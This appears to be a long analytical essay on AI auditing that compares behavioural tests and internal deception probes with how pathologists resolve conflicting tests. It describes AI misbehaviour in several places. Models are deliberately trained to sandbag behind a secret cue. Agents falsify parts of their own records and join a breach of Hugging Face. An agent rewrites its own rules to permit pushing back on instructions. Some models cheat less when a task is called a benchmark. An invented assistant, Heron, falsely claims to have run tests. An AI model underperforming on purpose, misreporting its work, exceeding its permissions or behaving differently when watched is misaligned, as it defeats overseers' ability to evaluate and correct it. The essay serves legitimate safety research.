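The largest model's free answers were less accurate than the middle-sized model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. It was right in 93.7% of the rest. An auditor who saw only the overall score might have suspected that the model was hiding its ability, when most of the lost accuracy came from replies that didn't follow the answer format.

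In a second task, an ant walks across a grid and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is right. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of two or three steps, the margin reached an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. On paths of four to six steps, the figures were 0.538 and 0.581. The model thus answered YES to every question both in the first task, where it had usable information, and on the longer ant paths, where it had almost none.

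Moving the cut-off doesn't correct every wrong answer. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with the letters A and B, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options. The margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse, apparently because the model had matched the letters to the wrong meanings. Accuracy stayed at about 50% even with the best cut-off.

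An auditor with only black-box access can sometimes make the same repair. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy to 81.4% and moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while largely preserving the ranking. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, which suggests the extra text let it compute more.

The cut-off was already misplaced before the developers trained the model to follow instructions and please users. A misplaced cut-off could also explain the chance-level answers on CREAK, although Liu and colleagues did not test this. Villuri and colleagues' evidence is limited to artificial tasks and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and nobody had trained those models to hide anything. Training a model to conceal its ability could change the output probabilities as well as the answers, which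 would make the margin a less reliable guide.

### Conflicting evidence in a sandbagging game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI tested how auditors cope when someone has deliberately hidden a model's ability. Sandbagging, which means performing below one's true ability on a test, matters because developers and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs.

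A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two to perform like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a secret cue, which the organisers could use to confirm the hidden ability. The other three were not sandbagging. The red team also gave some models of both kinds harmless quirks that might attract suspicion.

A blue team of similar size received the models and their scores on tests of reasoning, coding, science, hacking and tic-tac-toe, but did not know which models were sandbagging. The team could compare each model with a small reference model it knew to be sound, but not with the other four models or with that model's original version.

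The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes. It then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models. A classification counted as correct if the team put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for a model that was sandbagging, or at 50% or less for one that was not.

| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's estimate without training | Estimate with training |
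| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbags on several tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on the hacking test only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one of five models without training and two of five with it. The team probably exaggerated its estimates, because the rules let it win only with confident ones. Its one success without training was partly luck, since it thought Oak was 92% likely to be sandbagging on the reasoning test, where Oak was not, and 75% likely on the hacking test, where Oak was.

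The behavioural evidence misled the team in both directions. Cedar's errors looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model, and the team's report named it as the only model fit to deploy. Yew was a copy of the reference model padded to look larger, so the team expected more of it and found it suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. The team also tried 16 extra instructions, expecting a sandbagging model's scores to jump, but Yew and the reference model improved more than Cedar did.

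In an easier practice round, the blue team had not wrongly accused any of the three models without added quirks. It had caught one of the two sandbagging models because that model made obviously deliberate errors, such as truncating results for no reason.

### Why the blue team set aside a correct probe

The deception probes correctly flagged Cedar. Across many tests, at both a middle layer and the final one, its scores were higher than on ordinary conversations and higher than the reference model's. No other model showed such a consistent rise. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that Cedar's scores fell when the prompt contained the secret cue, even when they compared only answers that were equally right or wrong. Tic-tac-toe was a puzzling exception, because Cedar's deception scores were higher in games it played correctly than in games where it blundered.

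The blue team did not rely on this evidence, for reasons that seem sound given what it knew:

- It had trained the probes on true and false statements made under instructions to play an honest or a dishonest character. Checks on similar examples went well, but the team remained unsure what the probes had learned, a problem that ambiguous labels make hard to rule out.
- Harmless quirks set off the probes on Baobab and Oak. The team could see this happening but had no clean way to subtract the effect.
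- Maple's scores looked high against the team's small set of ordinary conversations. Taylor and colleagues later found that the effect vanished with a larger and more varied set.
- The probe on Oak's final layer failed a basic check, because its scores did not rise when the team told Oak to underperform. The team rightly discarded it.

Taylor and colleagues write that relying on the probes would have given somewhat better predictions, but that the team could hardly have justified high confidence in them. In a separate commentary, *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, Taylor and Bloom remain puzzled that the probes failed altogether on Oak but only produced false alarms on Baobab, which had the same quirks.

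### What training on one correct example revealed

Once training was available, the blue team chose a question that the suspect model kept getting wrong and a stronger model got right. It trained the suspect repeatedly on the stronger model's one correct transcript, then reran the whole test. After the game, Taylor and colleagues did the same for the tests the team had not reached, including the hacking test for Oak and tic-tac-toe.

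| Model and test | Score before | Score after training on one example | Score with the secret cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar, reasoning | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Cedar, science | 37% | 54% | 45% |
| Oak, hacking | 28% | 64% | 41% |
| Baobab (sound), science | 55% | 65% | No cue |
| Reference model (sound), reasoning | 61% | 71% | No cue |
| Maple (sound), tic-tac-toe | 5% | 59% | No cue |

A single example restored full performance wherever the two models had been sandbagging. But the gain can include ordinary learning as well as hidden ability, and an auditor sees only the total. Oak gained 36 percentage points on the hacking test although it had been hiding only 13. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test although it had been hiding nothing, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. Tic-tac-toe is an extreme case, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could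 win by copying the moves in the example.

The team also tried training a model on one test and measuring it on another. This worked for Cedar, whose hacking score rose by 17 points after training on a science question. Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking, did not improve, and the blue team mistakenly took this as a sign that it wasn't sandbagging. The method can miss selective sandbagging, because training a model on tests where it already does its best may not stop it from sandbagging on others.

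The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary for general readers, distinguishes removing sandbagging from detecting it. A developer who trains every model on correct examples before testing can measure their ability fairly without knowing which models were holding back. The institute still considers detection important, because a model that sandbags may deceive in other ways. It also notes that outside testers often lack the access needed for this training.

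The game involved one blue team and ten models, counting the practice round, so it can't provide error rates for any method. The planted models may also differ from models that sandbag without being built to. Taylor and Bloom point out that the red team built the underperformance directly into the models, whereas a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might have to reason about when to do so, and its written reasoning could reveal the sandbagging. Such a model might also resist training in a way these models did not.

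### An order of checks for conflicting results

Conflicting results do not cancel out, as the worked example showed, so an auditor has to look for the cause. Pathologists faced with a conflict check the specimen and the assay before running further tests. The studies of language models support a similar order, which starts with the cheapest explanations:

1. Check that the two results concern the same thing.
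2. Check that the probe works on this particular model.
3. Examine the probabilities behind the answer, and ask again in a different format.
4. Change the model's activations or train it, and observe whether its behaviour changes.
5. If the conflict remains, report it as unresolved.

A model's answer and a probe of its internals can seem to disagree because they measure different things. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result in chains of arithmetic and had models finish the calculation. On all five model set-ups, a probe detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98, but the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong. The probe detected an error in the context, and the model sometimes recovered from it and still answered correctly. When the researchers responded to a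 positive probe by telling the model to recheck its work, this spoiled right answers about as often as it corrected wrong ones.

Where in the text an auditor applies the probe also matters. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of whether models' written explanations are faithful, warns that a probe applied after the explanation may only recover what the model has just written. If it does, agreement between the probe and the explanation is no evidence that the explanation matches the earlier computation. The auditor should therefore take readings before the answer as well as after it.

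The blue team's experience supports two tests of whether a probe works. Instructing the model to misbehave should raise the probe's score, and a large, varied set of ordinary conversations should not. An auditor should also train several probes with different instructions, because Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of training instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well deception probes performed. A single general-purpose probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, whereas using the best probe for each type of deception, chosen after the results were known, improved it by 0.108. An alarm that appears with one reasonable probe but not with others is weak evidence.

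A probe can also predict a model's errors while detecting little that is specific to that model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that probes using a different model's activations predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly about as well as probes using its own. Models tend to get the same questions right, so both probes may mostly detect which questions are easy. The paper therefore includes a separate analysis of questions on which the models differ. An auditor could do the same before concluding that a model had private knowledge of its own error.

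A probe that works on easy cases may not work on disputed ones. *Why2Speak* trained probes on examples where a model's stated reason matched the correct label, then tested them on the roughly 85 examples where it did not. The probes were only modestly reliable on those examples, and the uncertainty was wide because there were so few.

A negative probe result needs the same scrutiny when the behaviour looks bad. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated instructed deception from truthful replies with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, but its AUROCs were 0.53 to 0.72 for deception that arose without instruction. Hollinsworth and colleagues also got their worst result on the sandbagging model that underperforms at mathematics. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence against deception when a model's behaviour is suspicious. *Difficulties with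 Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that better probes might not fix this, because different kinds of deception may not share one consistent internal signal.

When a model's answer and a probe disagree, the auditor can check the probabilities behind the answer. If either the answer or the probe is unsure, Liu and colleagues' results favour treating the disagreement as uncertainty and combining the two. If the answer is confidently wrong, the auditor can compare the margin between the answer probabilities with the probe, move the cut-off, add worked examples and change the answer labels. If the disagreement then disappears, it probably came from how the auditor asked the question.

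The model's output probabilities may also be as good a warning sign as the disagreement. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 models lists that paired eight nouns with eight actions, added random text, and asked which action went with one of the nouns. They scored each answer by the probe's confidence, with a minus sign if the probe disagreed with the model. This score predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.079 AUROC. Its lead over entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities, was only 0.025, with an interval that included zero.

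A disagreement also doesn't show whether the answer or the probe is right. When a model answered wrongly, the probe identified the correct action in a median of 29% of cases. This is well above the 12.5% expected from choosing among the eight actions at random, but the probe was still wrong in most cases.

Ravulapalli and colleagues next steered eight models away from the answer they had given and towards the probe's reading. Accuracy rose on all eight, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Steering in random directions of the same size corrected only 2% to 18% of the wrong answers, so the probe's direction did influence the output. But steering towards the probe's reading also made some correct answers wrong. Depending on the model, 64% to 97% of the answers that were already correct stayed correct.

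A probe can be right even if steering has no effect. Steering one model towards the known correct answer fixed only 18% of its errors, which means the chosen layer had little control over what the model wrote. An auditor should therefore try steering towards a known correct answer before drawing any conclusion from a failed steering attempt.

For suspected sandbagging, training the model on a correct example is the stronger check, provided the example comes from the test on which the auditor suspects underperformance. The auditor should also train a model of similar ability that is not suspected of sandbagging in the same way, because only a much larger gain in the suspected model points to hidden ability.

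### Conflicts that these checks cannot resolve

A case like Oak's could remain unresolved after all of these checks. The transcripts were ambiguous, the probe failed its own validation, and training on other tests changed nothing. Training on the hacking test would have produced a large gain, but sound models gained up to 70 points on tic-tac-toe. To judge whether a gain is suspicious, an auditor needs to know how much a sound version of the same model would have gained, and usually has no such version. Taylor and colleagues found that even their different prompts became informative once they compared each model with its original. Developers could give auditors earlier versions of a model, though these would need to be similar in ability and known to be sound.

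Training also needs a correct example to train on. For open-ended work such as research, people may be unable to supply one, or even to judge whether the model did its best. The method would also fail if the model recognised the training and performed well only during it.

The hardest conflict is what Liu and colleagues called "deception", where a confident answer contradicts a confident and well-tested probe. The checks can show that the activations contained different information from the answer, and sometimes that this information can change the answer, but not that the model gave the false answer to mislead someone. The auditor can report the mismatch and list which checks failed and which nobody ran, but should leave intent open.

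## Where does the comparison with pathology hold, and where does it fail?

Pathologists have a standard place to record a case that their tests cannot settle. AI auditors could adopt the same practice now, because it does not require knowing how a tumour grows or how a model computes. The parts of pathology that carry over are mostly rules for handling two imperfect sources of evidence. The comparison fails where pathologists rely on decades of knowledge about what their tests measure.

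### Rules for handling evidence

Pathologists pair a tumour's appearance with molecular tests because each method misses things that the other catches. The same reasoning applies to pairing behavioural evaluations with internal probes in models. Matching the two kinds of evidence is easier in models, because an auditor can take activations from the same run that produced a reply, while a pathologist can rarely be certain that the stained slice and the tissue sent for sequencing held the same cells.

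The auditor has to decide what counts as the case. Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, describes an AI agent whose behaviour depended on a file of rules and personality traits. Over 30 days the file changed 14 times, and the agent made 12 of those changes itself. It deleted the phrase "eager to please" and gave itself permission to push back against instructions. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so examining them would have shown no change. An audit therefore needs to record the instructions, memory and tools along with the model's version, and to run the behavioural evaluations and internal probes on the same combination.

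Pathology's practice of reporting each result separately before the joint verdict also applies to AI audits. It lets later readers reconsider the verdict if the rules change, and it keeps the first reading from influencing the second. Two teams that cannot see each other's results would avoid the false leads that the *AuditBench* agents took from summaries of test conversations. But one kind of evidence can show an auditor where to look for the other, so a reasonable compromise is for each team to write down its first findings alone and share them afterwards.

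Auditors can repeat doubtful readings, as pathologists do. Repeating a behavioural test gives new information because a model's replies vary from run to run. But running the same probe on the same text again does not, because the model computes practically identical activations each time. To cross-check a probe, the auditor has to change something, such as the wording of the prompt or the examples used to fit the probe.

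Auditors could easily copy pathology's "unresolved" category, but they might find it hard to keep. In an audit, the WHO's labels NOS and NEC would become "not tested" and "tested, unresolved". A developer deciding whether to release a model will want a yes or a no, as doctors did when the HER2 guideline still had an equivocal result. But an auditor can leave a finding open without blocking the decision, because the developer has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which doesn't require knowing the cause of every result.

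### What pathologists know about their tests

Many molecular markers have a known place in a chain of causes. In tests for mismatch repair, staining measures one end of the chain and PCR the other, so when the two conflicted in the 31-year-old man's bowel tumour, the laboratory could look for a cause in between. Nobody has traced a comparable chain from a deception probe's direction to a lie, so if the probe flags a reply that looks honest, the auditor doesn't know which step to examine.

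A molecular marker also means the same thing from one patient to the next, so laboratories everywhere can use the same antibody. Activations have no fixed meaning across models, so researchers normally have to fit and validate a new probe for each model.

Pathologists don't always need to know the cause, though. Doctors use methylation classifiers because the resulting groups predict how patients fare. For AI models, the lack of such outcome data is therefore a more serious problem than not knowing the causes. The German-led study of children's brain tumours and MINDACT each covered more than a thousand patients. *AuditBench* used 56 versions of a single model, and Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on four. In both studies, researchers had planted or prompted the faults. Auditors have no comparable series linking audit results to how ordinary models later behaved in use.

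The size of a series limits what even a perfect record can show. If auditors clear n models and none later proves faulty, the highest failure rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 26% for ten models and 0.3% for 1,000. The formula also assumes that the models are independent, which successive versions from one developer are not. The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI developers, assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, so reaching 1,000 independent models of that kind could take a very long time.

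New laws on reporting incidents will help only a little. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a 2026 law, requires a state agency to report annually on serious incidents involving advanced models, starting in 2029. The act calls for anonymised and aggregated information, so researchers could not use the reports to match an incident with the audit of a particular model.

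The third difference is that tissue on a slide does not react to the pathologist. A model can react to an auditor, as Fable 5.2 did when it cheated much less often after the prompt called the task a benchmark. Agents can also tamper with the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face, reports that agents had falsified part of their own record in about 7% of the transcripts. They expected an automated scorer to check how they had reached their answers, although METR understands that OpenAI had not set up such a check. The falsifications that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. Training can also weaken probes, so a probe that worked on one version of a model may fail on the next.

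### What auditors can do that pathologists cannot

A pathologist has limited tissue and cannot grow the same tumour again under different conditions, but an auditor with full access to a model can run it as often as the budget allows, with and without a suspicious line in the prompt. *Behavioral and Mechanistic*, a blog post by someone who tests models at Amazon, points out that researchers can also disable part of a model, observe the effect, and then restore it exactly, which no neurosurgeon can do to a patient.

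The post goes too far when it also suggests that running thousands of copies is like having thousands of subjects. Copies of one model are more like slices of one tumour. Testing them can give a very precise result for that model, but no evidence of how often the same reading would mislead an auditor of a different model.

Researchers can partly make up for the missing case series by altering models. They can build a model organism, which is a model with a deliberately planted fault, and check whether their methods detect the fault. A pathologist can't give a healthy patient a tumour to test a stain. However, planted faults may not resemble natural ones.

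### Should behaviour or internals prevail?

AI auditors disagree about what a written rule for conflicting results should say.

One view is that behaviour is the reference standard, because people lose money or get hurt as a result of what a model does. On this view, an internal reading matters only if it predicts behaviour. The Illinois General Assembly took a similar approach when it defined catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage resulting from conduct such as an unsupervised cyberattack. Reis and La Cava (2025) also warn in *Towards Integrated Alignment* that a method for studying internals may measure concepts that have little to do with how well a model performs its task.

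Audit evidence should ultimately be judged against how the model behaves in use, over months and on inputs the auditor never sees. Behavioural tests only sample that behaviour, under conditions the model may recognise, so they don't automatically outrank internal readings. An internal reading could earn the authority that the H3 K27 alteration has in pathology by predicting a model's later behaviour better than its test results do.

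The evidence for giving internals that authority is weak so far. Internal tools did not improve predictions of behaviour in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, for example. For now, misconduct that testers have observed should outweigh a reassuring probe result.

The opposing view is that a model's internals are part of the definition of deception, because a false answer is a lie only if it differs from what the model represents as true. Pathologists likewise include the loss of one of two proteins in the definition of atypical teratoid/rhabdoid tumour. On this view, behavioural tests alone could never establish that a model lied. Its supporters also hope that lying leaves a trace in the internals. Reis and La Cava quote a remark from Anthropic that it may be very hard for a deceptive model to avoid "thinking" about deception.

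Even when a definition requires an internal state, a particular test for that state may be unreliable. A probe can mislead an auditor about what a model represents, just as the stain on the 31-year-old's tumour gave the wrong impression of whether the protein worked.

A mismatch isn't sufficient for deception either. Qwen3-0.6B produced hundreds of mismatches in its logic test, but a misplaced cut-off explains most of its wrong answers.

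Behaviour can also reveal what a model represents. A tester can expose the model organism that underperforms at mathematics in English by asking it the same questions in Spanish, without reading its activations. Courts establish fraud similarly, by comparing what people said with what they wrote and did at other times.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. An auditor judging whether a model is safe to release should rely most on the evidence that has better predicted how models behave, which currently means varied behavioural tests. To report that a model lied, an auditor needs evidence of what the model represented, which can come from its internals, its behaviour under other conditions, or preferably both.

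A study modelled on MINDACT could test whether behavioural tests or probes predict conduct better, but there are too few advanced models to treat each one as a single data point. Researchers could instead study one model across, say, 500 kinds of task. They would record what the behavioural tests and the probes each predict for each kind, then check those predictions against logs of the model's real use. Tasks on which the predictions conflict would be the most informative. The result would apply only to that model, and the developer would have to share the logs.

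### Other fields that combine two kinds of evidence

Neuropsychology could also guide AI audits. Neuropsychologists pair brain scans with tests of what a patient can do, and *Behavioral and Mechanistic* recommends their method for AI. The paper's main medical example is a study of 34 patients in Chandigarh, India, who had a missing piece of skull replaced. Doctors measured each patient's brain blood flow and tested their functioning a week before the operation and three months after it. Blood flow improved in 94% of the patients. Before the operation, 25 of the 34 patients were one point below the top of a five-point outcome scale, and afterwards all 34 were at the top.

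Both measurements improved, but pairing them did not show that one improvement caused the other. The doctors did not randomise the patients, so ordinary recovery over time could explain both changes. Nearly all the patients improved on both measures, so it was also hard to tell whether those with the greatest gain in blood flow were the ones who functioned better.

The more useful idea in the post is to intervene on a suspected cause and then repeat the behavioural test. In its AI example, Anthropic fixed a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its maximum activation. The model then brought up the bridge in answers about unrelated subjects, which showed that the feature influenced its output. Confirming a feature for deception would be harder, because a reader can spot a mention of a bridge more easily than a lie. The post includes no new experiments on models, so it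 provides no evidence that this method improves audits.

Reis and La Cava draw on immunology and cybersecurity, which both deal with opponents that adapt. Immune systems use many types of cell to detect different threats, and security teams assume that any single defence will eventually fail. Reis and La Cava conclude from these practices that AI developers should combine behavioural and internal methods, keep checking a model after release, and avoid using the same method both to correct a model and to check it. Pathology's rules leave out this last principle because a stained slide, unlike a model, cannot learn to pass a test.

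Combining many methods also produces more false alarms, which Reis and La Cava list among the drawbacks. If ten independent detectors each wrongly flag 2% of sound models, about 18% of sound models (1 − 0.98¹⁰) will trigger at least one false alarm. The immune system faces a similar problem with T cells that attack the body's own tissue. It exposes young T cells to the body's own molecules and eliminates those that bind too strongly. Checking a probe against ordinary conversations similarly screens for false alarms. Reis and La Cava cite a few studies that combined behavioural and internal methods, but they have not compared their full set of principles with a single method.

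Jeong proposes a medical discipline for AI models, with a diagnosis in five layers: the model's internals, its behaviour, the instructions and environment around it, the pathways between causes and effects, and change over time. The first layer is working software, which Jeong has demonstrated on four cases. Jeong acknowledges that the second is only partly developed, the other three are just concepts, and the proposed treatments are entirely theoretical. A related theory of how weights and environment together produce behaviour rests on 60 controlled experiments with 720 agents. Those experiments may show that the environment matters, but they don't measure the accuracy of a diagnosis.

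Jeong argues that medicine and AI share a problem, because experts in both have to maintain a complex system whose internal states they cannot see directly. Even if they do, the same categories might not be useful in both fields. Jeong has already named conditions such as "Shell Drift Syndrome", which has diagnostic criteria but little clinical testing behind it. The pathologists at Haarlem, by contrast, wanted evidence before they settled on a definition. The most useful additions in Jeong's scheme are the layers for environment and change over time. The agent that rewrote its own rules shows why an audit needs them.

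### A four-layer report on an invented model

The Haarlem format needs only small changes to suit an AI audit. Suppose a developer plans to sell Heron, an invented coding assistant, to businesses. An auditor wants to know whether Heron claims to have run software tests that it never ran, and whether it represents those claims as false. The table shows the report the auditor could write with access to Heron's activations, and the one they could write from its replies and activity logs alone.

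| Layer | With activations | Without activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Integrated finding (written last) | Heron makes false claims about testing. Whether it represents them as false: tested, unresolved | Heron makes false claims about testing. Whether it represents them as false: not tested |
| 2. Behaviour | False claims in 12 of 400 tasks, and in 1 of 400 when the prompt mentions a benchmark | The same |
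| 3. Severity | Moderate: customers might release untested code, but Heron cannot release it itself | The same |
| 4. Internal measurements | The probe flagged 7 of the 12 false claims and 8 of the 388 other reports. A text-only classifier flagged 6 and 8. Steering had no more effect than random directions | None: the developer gave no access |

The behavioural layer establishes the main fault, because the logs record which tests Heron ran. The rate of false claims is 3% (95% interval about 1.6% to 5.2%). The rate may be higher in real use, since Heron made far fewer false claims when the prompt mentioned a benchmark.

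The probe caught only one more false claim than a classifier that read the text, so the internals added little. It missed five, for which there are at least two possible explanations: the claims may have been mistakes about what Heron had done, or they may have been lies that the probe failed to detect. Steering could have helped to decide between these explanations, but it had no clear effect, so the right entry is "Tested, unresolved". If steering had reduced the false claims much more than random directions did, the auditor could have reported that the direction influenced the claims, but not that Heron intended to mislead anyone.

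Both versions of the report support the same immediate advice to check every claim about testing against the logs. The internal evidence would matter more if there were no logs, or if the developer were deciding whether to retrain Heron to be more honest or to keep better track of its work.

The severity layer is weaker than a tumour's grade because pathologists base a grade on how earlier patients with similar tumours fared, whereas "moderate" is the auditor's judgement about possible consequences. The full report should have a header with Heron's version, instructions and tools, since a change to any of them could change the result. It should also list recommended checks that nobody ran and explain why, as the Haarlem guidelines require for missing molecular tests.

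### Who could write such a report?

Most outside auditors could not fill in the fourth layer, because developers seldom let them measure activations. Goyal and colleagues describe a continuing struggle in which auditors ask for more access and companies refuse, to protect trade secrets and private data. They suggest that the two sides could bargain, and that a developer that won't share internals could offer more queries or computing power instead. In Heron's case, more queries would make the 3% estimate more precise but would not provide the missing internal measurements.

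The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much an outside team can learn without them. OpenAI first invited the three investigators for two days and, METR reports, brought them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. From this they could reconstruct how roughly 700 agents had joined the attack.

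The terms of the investigation limited what the team could find out. The seven agreed questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

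The investigators also could not rerun the model, so they lost the main advantage that AI auditors have over pathologists. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The two main sources of data, the messages and the transcripts, did not record activations. In the four-layer format, METR's findings would fill the behavioural layer in unusual detail and leave the internal layer empty.

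Because they had a lot of text and little time, the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR says its AI assistants made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. It noticed no case of them lying but could not rule it out.

Goyal and colleagues note that OpenAI did not have to report the breach under California's SB 53 because that law defines a reportable incident narrowly. The Illinois definition includes a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's monitoring, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to elicit such deception. The agents in the breach were taking a test of hacking, not of deception, so it is unclear how Illinois would have treated a similar case.

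Illinois was the third US state to regulate developers of advanced models, after California and New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Of the three, only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement begins in January 2028 and applies to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, proposes audits at the federal level.

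The Illinois audit examines the company more than the model. The act requires the auditor to assess whether the developer has complied with its rules on safety frameworks and public disclosure, and to review the developer's internal controls. The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for this work, but the developer may insist on review at its own offices and restrict note-taking. If a developer committed in its framework to measuring the model's internals, the auditor could check whether it had done so, but the act does not require that commitment. The auditor must describe the methods used and the information reviewed, so a reader should be able to tell which kinds of evidence the auditor never saw.

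The EU's code of practice comes closer to supporting a four-layer report. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls that chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects these companies to test their models.

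Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the code's rules on outside testing. Companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models and must give them adequate access, such as access to activations, gradients, the raw scores behind each token and versions of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. This would be enough for most of the measurements in Heron's fourth layer. But a company need not use outside evaluators if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it cannot find any after reasonable efforts. The code also does not specify how much access is adequate for a particular test.

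The Commission could also examine a model itself. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the rules, including by requesting access to models. To use that power well, it needs people who can interpret the results. When the code came out in 2025, the chairs who drafted its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and recruit leading technical experts.

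Private auditors may be scarce too. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois act's requirements to shrink the pool of candidates considerably in the short term. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the independence the act requires. Under the act, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate.
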